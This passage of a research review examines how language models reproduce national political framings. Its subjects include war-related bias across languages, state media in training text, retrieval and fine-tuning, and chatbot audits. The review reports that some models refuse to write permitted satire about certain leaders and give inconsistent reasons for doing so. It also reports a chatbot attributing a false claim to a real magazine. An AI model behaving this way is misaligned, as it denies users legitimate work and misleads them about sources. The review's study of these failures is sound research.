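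Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland leaned most towards Ukraine, after Ukraine itself. The Central African Republic, Mali, the Maldives, Algeria and Laos leaned least. Chupilkin compared the country scores with three outside measures.

| Outside measure | Countries | Correlation with balance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public with a favourable view of Russia (Pew, 2024) | 35 | 0.57 |
| Votes against Ukraine, or abstentions, on six UN resolutions of 2022–23 | 183 | 0.38 |
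| Aid to Ukraine as a share of GDP | 41 | −0.71 |

All three correlations have the sign expected if the answers followed the world's political divisions. They kept that sign in each model separately and changed little when Chupilkin left out any one pair of statements. The published margins of error are too narrow because they account for random variation in the statements and the models' replies, but not in the choice of countries. For the Pew comparison, the published range is 0.44 to 0.62, but treating the 35 countries as a random sample would widen it to roughly 0.29 to 0.76.

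Models' poor grasp of some languages may also explain part of the pattern. A model that hardly understands Sango may give middling scores to every statement, which moves the balance towards zero. Since every language leans towards Ukraine, a move towards zero looks like sympathy for Russia. Several of the countries at the Russian end have official languages with little text online, and Chupilkin checked the translations only automatically. A poor grasp of the language can't explain the gap between Swedish and Mandarin, both of which models know well. It also doesn't easily explain the correlation with aid, which is the strongest of the three and covers mostly European donors with well-documented languages.

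### One verdict at different strengths

These results are mixed evidence of homogenisation. The models partly preserve the ranking of countries by support for Ukraine, but they put every country on Ukraine's side. A reader in Bamako gets a weaker version of the verdict given to a reader in Vilnius, though their governments disagree about the verdict itself. If real newspapers from the 197 countries rated the twenty statements, some would surely score above zero, and *Izvestia* would score far above it. Nobody has collected such ratings, so the loss of variety has not yet been measured.

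A shared lean is not necessarily a fault. Some of the statements depend on law as much as on opinion, such as whether internationally recognised borders support Ukraine's claim to Crimea, and a model might reasonably agree with that in any language. The average could also hide topics on which answers in some languages favour Russia. Still, a newsroom in Algiers that asked one of these models for background on the war would get an account closer to Poland's than the Algerian press might choose.

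The political theories of framing predict the link with votes and aid. Governments take positions for reasons of security and trade, their countries' media largely follow, and models learn from the media. Chupilkin suggests that models also pick up the strategic narratives that both belligerents spread in third countries' languages. But the cultural theories predict the same correlations. Estonians and Poles remember Soviet domination, and that memory could shape their votes, their aid and what they write online, without any of these causing the others.

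Some countries also share a language, which makes the comparison less clear. North and South Korea, for example, would get the same score, although they voted on opposite sides at the UN. Repeating the study after a government has changed its policy would be more informative. If the balance in that country's language moved within a few years, politics would be the better explanation. Otherwise, memory would be.

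### American and Chinese models

Chupilkin tested only American models. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, varied the developer's country as well as the language, and had the models write texts instead of giving ratings. They used 13,374 news articles to identify 30 issues that American outlets had raised about China and 30 that Chinese outlets had raised about the United States. They put each issue, worded in three ways, into 100 templates based on real requests, such as "Write a letter to my boss about X". With every prompt in both English and Chinese, each of the four models received 36,000 prompts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled every response as wholly or mostly favourable to the issue, neutral, mostly or wholly critical, or a refusal. Its labels agreed well with people's on a test sample, with an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1.

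Subtracting the critical texts from the favourable ones in their results gives the following, in percentage points.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (American) | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama-3.3 (American) | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Chinese) | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen-3 (Chinese) | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

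On the China issues, three of the four models went from mostly critical to mostly favourable when only the language changed. GPT-4o-mini, which had not been given a Chinese persona, wrote mainly neutral texts in English about Xi Jinping's approach to governance and mainly supportive ones in Chinese.

On the American issues, the two Chinese models were more critical in Chinese, while the two American models were slightly more favourable. The effect of the language therefore depended on who had built the model, and using Chinese did not bring out a single "Chinese" position. Some of the change may be a more positive tone in Chinese, since all four models wrote a larger number of wholly favourable texts in Chinese on both sets of issues. The labels also record approval of the issue, not of the country. Because the American issues came from Chinese news, they include panda diplomacy and a summit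 between China, Japan and South Korea, and a text that praises either counts as favourable.

Averaged over all the issues, language shifted the mix of labels a little more than the developer's country did (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.066 against 0.056). Language mattered most for Chinese governance, technology policy and the pandemic, while the developer's country mattered more than language for subjects such as American influence in Latin America. Lim and Röttger call their findings about the developer's country only descriptive, because American and Chinese models differ in many ways besides where they were made. Neutral text was the most common kind in every combination of model, language and topic, at 43 to 67 per cent, which is the cautious form of uniformity.

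Chinese models differ in how much they favour China. Bladon and Bent had models judge which of two countries had acted more justifiably, and included four small Chinese models. Only Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 clearly favoured China, at odds of about 18 to 1. The other three were close to neutral or leaned mildly against China. Qwen's preference also depended on the other country. It favoured China over the United States at about 77 to 1 but over Indonesia at about 2 to 1, so it seems to reflect China's rivalries more than a general loyalty to China.

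### State media in the training text

Training text is the obvious candidate for a cause. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated it in *State media control influences large language models* (2026), which reports six linked studies, mostly of China. They started with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had either scripted for newspapers or distributed through an official app for studying Xi Jinping's thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for pages that shared long strings of words with those articles.

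More than 3.1 million pages matched, which is 1.64 per cent of the Chinese text and about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Commercial models seem to have been trained on this material too. When the team gave GPT and Claude models the first half of a typical 20-word state phrase, the models completed it almost exactly in 3 to 10 per cent of cases, at least as often as they completed other common Chinese phrases.

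Li and colleagues report a much lower figure. State outlets supply only 0.2 per cent of the Chinese pages in their state media collection, but the two teams counted different things. Li's team counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight's team counted matching wording on any website, and only 12 per cent of Waight's matches were on known government or news sites. Twelve per cent of Waight's 1.64 per cent is about 0.2 per cent, which is close to Li's figure. The collections differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that most state wording enters training data through other people's websites, and that blocking Xinhua's domain would leave nearly all of it in.

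Li and colleagues also traced state media over time, separating independent public broadcasters such as the BBC from outlets whose editorial line a government controls. The controlled outlets' share of English-language state media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025.

Despite that figure, controlled outlets' share of all English pages hardly changed over the same period. State media of both kinds fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of those pages, and multiplying the shares gives a change from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent for controlled outlets. The late jump, from about 60 to 93 per cent, happened because independent outlets began blocking web crawlers. The size of the rise also depends on which year's labels are used. The team applied 2025 classifications to every year, and these count the agency that runs Voice of America as controlled, which earlier editions did not.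 With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33 to 82 per cent.

State media make up a much larger share of the pages in smaller languages, including 17.8 per cent in Uyghur and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian. More than half of those state media pages come from controlled outlets. Norwegian Nynorsk has almost the same share as Belarusian, but all of its state media pages come from independent broadcasters.

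### What the text does to a model

Finding state text in the training data doesn't prove that it changes a model's answers, so Waight and colleagues tested its effect on Llama 2, an open model that had been trained on very little Chinese. They continued its pre-training on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news that the state had scripted, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or ordinary web pages. They then gave every version the same English post-training and used GPT-4o to judge whether its answers about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

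All three sets made the model more favourable, but the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80 per cent of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web pages both answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in English. It also carried over to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some characters with Chinese.

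This is the best causal evidence available that training on state text can lead a model to reproduce a national account, because only the training text varied. It probably overstates the effect in commercial systems. Models retain text from late in training better than earlier text, and these articles came at the end of pre-training. The model's training data also contained little other Chinese text.

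The evidence for commercial models is indirect. The team asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers so that readers could not tell which language they came from, and had nine research assistants pick the one more favourable to China. They chose the answer to the Chinese question 75 per cent of the time. On questions that were not about China, the figure was 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People judged only GPT-3.5, but with a language model as the judge, the figures were 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus, each higher than for a smaller model from the same company. Using the same method, the team found DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 per cent of prompts. These percentages measure how often one answer is more favourable than the other, but not by how much.

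The last study looked beyond China, at 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of its main language's speakers, so text in that language is more likely to reflect one country's media. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable to its government and institutions answers in its own language tended to be, compared with answers in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages differed little, or those in the local language were slightly less favourable.

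Press freedom correlates with wealth, the amount of text online and perhaps sincere public opinion, so the comparison between countries could not establish the cause on its own. Together with the Llama experiment, it makes media control a plausible explanation. The pattern also fits indexing quite well, because the text contains officials' disagreements where they argue in public and one official line where they never do.

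### Text against post-training

Bladon and Bent seem to reach the opposite conclusion, since most of their models showed little preference between countries until post-training. Qwen 2.5 began very slightly against China and acquired its strong preference only during post-training. All three Western models moved against China at the same stage.

The two findings are compatible because the studies asked different questions. Waight's team asked about China's actual institutions and leaders, which scripted news covers extensively. Bladon and Bent asked about invented incidents, such as an aircraft that strays over a border and is shot down, and swapped the countries' names. No article in the training text describes those incidents, so the model has to extend an attitude to a new case, and post-training may teach it to do that consistently.

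Bladon and Bent's own figures also show a slight effect of the training text. Before any post-training, all seven models leaned further towards China in Chinese than in English. The shifts were small, and two of the results are doubtful (one model hardly ever gave a permitted answer, and another may not have been a pure pre-trained model). But all seven would shift the same way by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. A reasonable reading is that pre-training gives a model several national accounts, loosely tied to their languages, and that post-training determines which one it favours when nobody specifies one.

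### Giving the model documents to read

Text can also influence a model after training. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Li and colleagues used this method to ask four models from 2024 the BorderLines questions, retrieving passages from state media.

In one condition, the models received each question in a country's language, along with passages only from that country's state media. When the passages were in English and written for foreign readers, the bias score rose above 100 per cent for Llama 3.1 and Command-R. A score that high means the models named the controlling country more than twice as often in its own language as in its rivals' languages. Passages from domestic outlets in the local language had a smaller effect. The English passages may be more forceful, or the models may give more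 weight to English text, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. When the models received passages from all the claimants together, their answers became more consistent across languages.

The researchers also report that state media made the answers less factual, while Wikipedia made them more so. This finding is weaker than it sounds because they scored the answers against Wikipedia, and a model that has just been given the relevant article should score well.

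The experiment suggests that an editor who wants the Russian account of an event could give the model five Russian articles about it and ask for a summary, instead of using a persona. This avoids relying on what the model learned in training, and it would work for last week's events. It also means two newsrooms with the same model could publish quite different accounts if their search tools drew on different archives.

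### Models trained on one side's posts

A more laborious alternative is fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples. Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025), in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, fine-tuned models on Telegram posts by Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers from early in the war. They compared these with models that had only a persona prompt, such as "You are a Russian military blogger analyzing events from a pro-Russian perspective." Experts identified each community's typical responses to the killings at Bucha and the bombing of the Mariupol theatre. Software then sorted real posts and model outputs into these response types. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the model outputs from the real posts, where 0 means an identical mix of response types.

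| Real posts | Fine-tuned model | Persona prompt | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, on Bucha | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Ukrainian, on Bucha | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Russian, on Mariupol | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Ukrainian, on Mariupol | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

A one-sentence instruction did almost as well as training on thousands of posts. The differences between the first two columns are about as large as the variation between runs. The figures match the paper's figures for a Llama model with only three billion parameters, so larger models should have no more difficulty.

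The design also addresses a concern about all persona tests, that the model may be reciting articles it has read about a famous event. Gerard and colleagues suppressed the parts of each model that carried its knowledge of Bucha, after which one model described Bucha as a town in Austria. When they then asked about alleged crimes by Russian troops in an unnamed Ukrainian town, the Russian versions still called the reports staged or unproven. These versions had evidently learned how these bloggers treat accusations, and could respond the same way without knowledge of the event.

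This is the closest thing so far to evidence of recovery in free text, with real writing from both sides as the reference, but the test is coarse. The Russian posts on Bucha fell into only three categories (it was a hoax, the authorities have refuted it, or neither), so a model could match the mix by producing each kind of denial in roughly the right proportion. Military bloggers are also among the most predictable writers in either country, so a model that can imitate them might still fail to imitate a business reporter in Moscow. In addition, the prompt supplied the pro-Russian slant.

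Fine-tuning a model for a country's language does not necessarily make it favour that country's political positions either. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four models built on Google's Gemma 3, including Lapa, adapted for Ukrainian, and Saiga, adapted for Russian. Each model had to divide 100 per cent between a Russian state claim, such as that Ukraine's government is a Nazi regime, and the opposing position. Across ten such claims in Russian, Saiga gave the opposing position an average of 78 per cent, while Lapa gave it only 50.5 per cent.

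Kamińska and Klynina suspect that Lapa's extra text was mostly literary and everyday Ukrainian, while Saiga's included political argument, but they did not examine either collection. The percentages are also unreliable. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma wrote that the evidence for distinctness was stronger, but then rated distinctness at only 35 per cent. With a more casual prompt, the rating was 75. Even so, training on the bloggers' posts, which argued a side, led a model to argue that side, whereas training on text that was merely in a country's language did not.

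### Whether English hides what a persona can do

An English-only test probably understates what some personas can produce, though none of these studies measured this directly. With no persona, GPT-4o-mini's texts on China issues went from 22 points critical in English to 13 points favourable in Chinese, so a Chinese persona writing in English starts from the more critical baseline. Some framing can't appear in English, such as the Russian choice between *na Ukraine* and *v Ukraine*, so an English test can't show whether a model chooses correctly.

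The loss may be smaller for Russia. Asking in Russian barely moved Chupilkin's models from the average, so the language alone would add little to a Russian persona. Language may also add little when the prompt gives an explicit instruction, since the Chinese patriot prompt already produced the Chinese choice in more than 90% of cases in English. Language may matter most when the persona is only a label. In *Poli-Bias*, where the prompt named the user's country, two Qwen models wrote more softly for users from the aggressor's side, but no model wrote significantly more harshly for users from the country under attack.

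A researcher could settle the matter by prompting the model in Russian and in English, with and without a Russian persona in each language. The difference between the two texts in each language is the persona's effect in that language. If the effect is larger in Russian, English-only tests have been underrating the model. The researcher would have to compare frames that coders had identified in the original languages.

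The text a persona can draw on in any language depends on who has written in it. Governments publish a great deal of free text that crawlers can access, and other sites copy their wording. Independent public broadcasters have begun to block crawlers. In Chinese, the official account of the leadership is therefore abundant, while censors have removed much of what critics wrote. A model asked for 50 letters from Chinese citizens could draw on thousands of examples of the foreign ministry's version. To represent people whose posts censors deleted within the hour, it would have to guess or rely on what exiles and foreigners wrote.

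## Observation of newsrooms and public chatbots

Researchers chose the prompts in the experiments, but in ordinary use journalists and readers choose them, usually for some purpose other than testing the model. Whether AI makes political reporting more uniform therefore depends partly on how much people use models for news and what they ask the models to do with it.

### How much news passes through models

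*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection software classified about 9 per cent of 186,000 articles from American newspaper websites as partly or wholly AI-generated. AI text was more common in small local papers and on subjects such as the weather, so the share in foreign political news may be lower. The figure also excludes articles that reporters wrote themselves after using a model to find sources or translate a speech.

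Readers also get news directly from chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey of 48 markets, 7 per cent of people said they used a chatbot for news each week, as did 15 per cent of those under 25. Those shares have probably grown since. Many other people read AI summaries without choosing to, because search engines place them above the links, and Google's users cannot opt out of them. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Google produced a summary for 27 of 30 questions.

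### What journalists delegate

*How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (Yu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who work in or with news organisations: ten in Germany, four in China and two in Malaysia. The interviewees were generally willing to let a model change an article's form, such as its length, language or tone, but wanted to keep control of its meaning.

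Form and meaning are hard to separate. One employee of a German public broadcaster pointed out that "they opened their shops again" is neutral, while "they could open their shops again" hints that somebody had been stopping them. A model asked only to simplify a report could easily make that change, and so alter the framing by suggesting a cause.

Models also affect which sources a journalist sees. A journalist in China said that an AI assistant couldn't find Arabic material about a Middle Eastern foundation. It also couldn't search official accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, where some companies and newer media outlets publish all their material. It returned only the journalist's own earlier articles on one familiar topic. A foreign correspondent who used such a tool to research Chinese opinion might find Xinhua's English service and miss the commentary that Chinese readers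 were discussing.

The interviewees mostly treated these gaps as technical faults that a better prompt might fix, and seldom as a loss of perspectives. A missing source is also hard to notice. In one check, Yu and colleagues asked three AI systems a question that could be answered from a publicly accessible German investigation. Two failed to find the figures and the third gave wrong ones. All three answered correctly when given the investigation's web address, but a journalist would have to know about the investigation to supply it.

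The team also had models rewrite 12 articles for five audiences, including specialists and readers with an intermediate command of the language. A researcher had listed two to four essential pieces of information in each article. The rewrites always kept the main idea but only about 75 per cent of the essential pieces. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised that share by about 5 percentage points. Of the essential pieces that appeared in Gemini's versions for intermediate readers and specialists, about a third appeared in only one of the two.

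The essential pieces included qualifications about the evidence. If a model drops "according to the Russian defence ministry", the ministry's claim becomes the newspaper's own. But the test was small, with at most 48 essential pieces in all, and its audiences differed in knowledge and reading ability, not nationality.

### Summaries and professional values

A newsroom might reduce the framing that a model adds by training it on the newsroom's own work. Pastorino and Moosavi compared models' summaries of BBC articles with human ones and found that models trained on the human summaries framed the news less often than other models, by an estimated 8 to 19 percentage points. Such training would presumably also teach a model the outlet's usual framing.

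One example casts doubt on the labels. A human-written summary was labeled unframed even though it said that tagging basking sharks off Scotland had given scientists valuable insights. GPT-3's summary mentioned only that several sharks had been tagged over three summers, but it was labeled framed because it supposedly presented the tagging as dangerous to the sharks. Many readers would reverse these labels.

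In *Going with the Mainstream*, Kang, Vos and colleagues (2026) examined professional values instead of texts. They asked GPT-4o questions from the Worlds of Journalism Study, an international survey, about the role of journalists, how they establish facts and what ethical rules they follow. They compared the model's answers with those of journalists in the United States, Britain and Germany.

GPT-4o's answers were most like those of politically centrist, full-time journalists whose employers had a background in television. They were less like those of right-leaning journalists, part-timers and those without a degree. Among journalists from the three countries, the Germans were the closest match overall, which is a little surprising for an American model.

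This suggests that GPT-4o's default values are those of the professional mainstream, but it is weak evidence about national framing. The questions were about journalism, not particular events, and all three countries are Western democracies. One of the survey's dimensions runs from adversarial to loyal towards people in power. Journalists at Russian or Chinese state media might differ most from GPT-4o on that dimension, but the comparison didn't include them. Kang and colleagues don't claim that the model's survey answers carry over into the articles it writes.

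### No measurement before and after adoption

None of these studies measures national framing before and after newsrooms adopted AI, so none can show that AI has made Russian and American reporting, for example, more alike.

Such an effect could be real and still hard to detect. Suppose that 9 per cent of political articles in two countries came from one model and had identical framing, while the rest stayed as they were. The gap between the two countries' average framing would shrink by 9 per cent, or by about 17 per cent (1 − 0.91²) on the squared scale used to correct for generation noise. Ordinary changes in the news could easily hide that. The effect would be larger if journalists also picked up a model's framing while using it for research.

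A researcher could look for the effect by comparing outlets that adopted AI with similar outlets in the same countries that did not. If coverage converged only among the adopters, AI would be a plausible cause. Comparing 2022 with 2026 would not be enough, because governments changed their policies between those years and their countries' media may have followed, as Bennett's theory predicts.

### How public chatbots handle false claims

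There is more evidence about what chatbots tell the public. NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, to test six chatbots with internet access on 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025. They asked each chatbot two questions about each narrative, a neutral one in the form "did this happen?" and a leading one in the form "why did this happen?"

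Across both wordings, the chatbots debunked the false narrative in about three-quarters of their 180 answers. In June 2026, for example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

AI search summaries did worse than chatbots. Google's summaries debunked most of the false narratives they addressed, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs. NPR also compared chatbots and AI summaries with ordinary search results, counting as failures only cases where nothing challenged the false narrative. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, and AI summaries failed more often.

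Google objected that the questions were rare and that some of the "failed" answers gave useful context. Most people will never ask about a particular monastery, so the failure rate does not describe everyday use. The test also covered only 15 narratives, and only in English.

These disputes are about facts, so uniformity is not necessarily a loss. If every chatbot in every country answers that Russia shelled the monastery, accounts of the shelling become more uniform and more accurate. The test is less informative about disputes over judgement, such as the one over Caracas, which no chatbot could settle by debunking either side.

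Chatbots from different countries can give different accounts of the same events. Ihor Samokhodskyi tested six AI models on seven facts about the war in Ukraine. He reported in the *Kyiv Independent* that Alice, Russia's most popular AI assistant, blames Ukraine and the West for starting the war when asked in Russian. It also calls the Bucha massacre staged. Alice's users therefore get the Kremlin's account without a persona prompt. Separate national chatbots could preserve differences between countries while giving most people in each country only one version.

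*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots declined to answer more often. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), a separate audit of 11 AI tools, found that the tools repeated false pro-China claims in 33 per cent of answers in Mandarin and 24 per cent in English.

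A chatbot that declines to answer can't spread a false claim, an advantage that these failure rates don't reflect. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the rate at which chatbots spread falsehoods doubled in the year after August 2024. During that year, developers made them answer more questions and gave them web access. These changes made the chatbots more useful for some questions but also exposed them to more bad sources.

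### Requests to criticise a leader

Refusal rates can also differ between countries. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, reports a test of ten commercial models from six companies in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States).

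The prompts named four targets in each place: a public office, a named leader, a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole. The models gave 13,524 usable answers to seven kinds of request, repeated five times. When asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick, they refused 14 per cent of requests about the permissive places and 34 per cent of those about the restrictive ones.

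Some explanations for the refusals were inconsistent. Models refused to write flyers criticising Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote them about Donald Trump or King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused to write a flyer about the Thai king, although the request came from Australia. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused.

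When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places, often because of the danger to the protester. That danger may justify caution for someone in Bangkok, but it doesn't explain why the models refuse to write a limerick for a user in Australia.

The cause of the gap is unclear because the two groups of countries also differ in wealth and in how much text critical of their leaders exists online. Repeating the prompts doesn't increase the number of countries compared. The Board tested the models through developers' interfaces, so public chatbots may behave differently.

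The same reluctance would affect a persona test, even though flyers and limericks are not news. A model that readily criticises Trump but resists criticising Xi can produce American dissent more easily than Chinese dissent. It would then make China look as united as its government claims, while reproducing some of the disagreement inside the United States.

### What wording changed in Persian

An audit of questions about Iran shows how much a user's vocabulary can affect the answer. Factnameh's *How five AI models source Iran-related information in Persian*, a joint project with Gazzetta, covered six topics: protests, the economy, the nuclear programme, internet controls, the hijab and the Green Movement, an opposition movement. Native speakers of Persian asked about each topic in six ways:

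- a neutral question
- a question about the future
- a leading question in the state's language
- a leading question in the opposition's language
- a request to check a state claim
- a request to check an opposition claim

That made 36 Persian prompts for each model, plus 12 in English for comparison. All the models could search the web. The researchers classified each answer as a refusal, aligned with the state, balanced, or challenging to the state, and recorded the sources it cited.

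ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually resisted loaded wording. When a question used a state term such as "sedition", ChatGPT tended to treat the state's account as one of several, while Claude more often rejected the premise outright. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral tended to adopt the question's terms and the explanation they implied. But Gemini wrote strongly critical accounts of the state when the question was neutral or used the opposition's terms.

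The chatbots also differed in their sources. State-aligned media made up 2 per cent of ChatGPT's sources and 16 per cent of both DeepSeek's and Mistral's. Gemini relied most on exile media, at 20 per cent, but even with these critical sources it could still follow the state's framing when the question was worded to encourage it.

Factnameh calls the audit a pilot. Each model received only six questions in the state's language, one per topic, so a single unusual answer could noticeably change its result. The team also had to switch from one Mistral model to another partway through. The contrast between resisting and copying a question's framing is plausible, but the ranking of particular models may not hold up in a larger test or for newer versions.

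### Default output and requested personas

Most readers get a model's default output, because the model adopts a national persona only if somebody asks for it. A reader who wants the Russian account of an event has to know that one exists and think it worth requesting. An editor or software developer could request it for them, but someone reading a search summary usually cannot choose the model's instructions.

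None of the audits counted how often people ask for a national viewpoint. If few do, even a Russian persona that matched Russian reporting perfectly would have little effect on what the public sees.

The loaded Persian questions fall somewhere between default output and a persona. A user who writes "sedition" has not asked the model to speak for the Iranian state, and may not notice that the word is one side's term. But if the model copies the wording, it gives that user something close to the state's account.

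Answers vary more across users when a model copies their wording, because supporters and opponents of the government receive different answers, but each person hears mainly the side they started with. A model that resists users' wording might give everyone a similar answer that describes several accounts. A researcher who measured only the differences between texts would conclude that this model had homogenised the news, even though each reader might encounter more perspectives.

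### Whether models should reproduce national framings

People who want models to reproduce national framings can appeal to freedom of information. The Oversight Board bases its argument on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to seek and receive information as well as to express opinions. The Board was defending criticism of governments, but the right to receive information plausibly covers governments' own accounts too. A negotiator or foreign editor needs to know how the other side justifies itself, even if the justification is bad.

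Other people may have their own reasons for holding a framing that serves a hostile government. Brazil, for example, also objected to the raid on Caracas, so a model that avoided criticism of the raid because it was useful to Moscow would leave out Brazil's position too.

One argument against having chatbots reproduce national framings is that states spread some of them deliberately. *Russian narratives today* (Mölder and Sazonov, 2025) describes how Moscow has used disinformation, fear and political allies to exploit divisions in Estonia, especially among Russian speakers. Russian propaganda still reaches people there through social media despite bans on Russian outlets, and a chatbot that repeated it in fluent Estonian would give it another route. Presenting a documented massacre and its denial as two national perspectives would also create false balance, by treating the claims as equally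 credible when the evidence strongly favours one.

A public benchmark from Estonia applies this concern to Russian propaganda. The government-sponsored Institute of the Estonian Language and Propastop, a volunteer group that tracks propaganda, together identified 14 categories of Russian narrative, according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). These include the status of Crimea, justifications for the war in Ukraine, the history of NATO and the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. Some of the benchmark's questions are neutral, some assume that a Russian claim is true, and some try to make the model produce misinformation.

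The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a test in which researchers asked 60 models 75 questions in English, Estonian and Russian, without web search. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each answer from 1 to 5, with 1 meaning the model repeated Russian talking points. Propastop's experts validated the grading. Claude Fable 5 led with an overall score of 95.2, and Mistral's models finished in the bottom third. A grader from the same company as the leading models may favour their style, so a second grader from another company would make the ranking more convincing.

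The benchmark tests whether a model resists Russian talking points, so a high score doesn't show that the model can explain the Russian position accurately. A model might do well by recognising and rejecting talking points, even if it couldn't say why many Russians find them persuasive. The categories also mix different kinds of dispute. The historical record settles whether the Soviet Union annexed Estonia by force, but Western scholars themselves disagree about how NATO's expansion affected Russian policy. A model that treated every criticism of NATO as propaganda would leave out that debate, even if it avoided false balance about Estonia.

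### Attributing a framing without endorsing it

A common reply is that a model can report a framing without adopting it. These two invented sentences show the difference:

> Russian officials call the raid an armed attack and say that Washington wants Venezuela's resources.

> The raid was an armed attack, carried out because Washington wants Venezuela's resources.

Both give the reader Russia's definition of the problem and its cause. Only the second presents them as the model's own conclusion.

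Attributing each view to its source is mostly enough for the raid on Caracas, because the dispute is mainly about judgement. Attribution is much less adequate when a factual claim is false. The sentence "Russian officials say that the killings in Bucha were staged" is true, but a reader who sees nothing else will be misinformed about Bucha, so the model's answer also has to include what the evidence shows.

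*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* sets a standard of this kind for political journalism. Its case study concerns Donald Trump's false claim in 2024 that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating people's pets. A model could fail by repeating the claim without saying it was false, by denying it without evidence, or by leaving it out, since it had affected public debate. The paper therefore supports reporting an influential false claim if the report properly refutes it.

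Auditors disagree on how to score attribution. The table shows how two audits' rules would score five possible answers about a false government claim.

| Answer | NPR | Factnameh |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to discuss the claim | Fail | Refusal |
| Rejects it at once, gives evidence and says who spread it | Debunk | Challenges the state |
| Repeats it at length and expresses doubt near the end | Muddled | Probably state-aligned |
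| Sets out both sides without saying which is right | Muddled or fail | Balanced |
| States it as fact | Fail | State-aligned |

If an answer sets out both sides and reaches no verdict, NPR counts it as a failure, while Factnameh counts it as balanced. Each rule suits its material, because all of NPR's narratives were false, whereas Factnameh's topics included the hijab and the economy, where people disagree about values as well as facts. Factnameh also didn't count an answer as state-aligned for citing Iranian state media, as long as the answer evaluated the source instead of endorsing it.

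Attribution worked well in one of NPR's examples, where the reader learned both the claim and why to doubt it. When asked how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

When NPR's researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. A video impersonating the magazine had made the claim, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread the video. The false attribution gave propaganda the authority of a well-known French publication. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

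Other attribution errors may be common. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries, according to NPR. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. The losses in Yu and colleagues' rewriting test suggest that a correct attribution can also disappear when another model shortens the text.

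Even accurate attribution can spread a claim. Indrek Kiisler's *Propastop and the 'Narva republic'* criticises Propastop for drawing attention to obscure accounts that promoted a separatist republic in the Estonian city of Narva. Propastop described the accounts as a threat but acknowledged it didn't know who ran them. The news site Delfi then picked up the story. Kiisler argues that Propastop gave the accounts publicity they would not otherwise have had. A chatbot is less likely to spread a claim when it answers a question about one the user has already seen than when it introduces an obscure one to rebut it.

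Attribution makes personas harder to defend than explanations. An explanation of Russia's position can attribute it to Russia in every paragraph, but a faithful imitation of an article by a Russian state journalist states the position directly, as the journalist would. Only the prompt shows that the article is an imitation, and the prompt is lost when someone copies the article elsewhere. A label above the text would help the first reader but could be lost in the same way.

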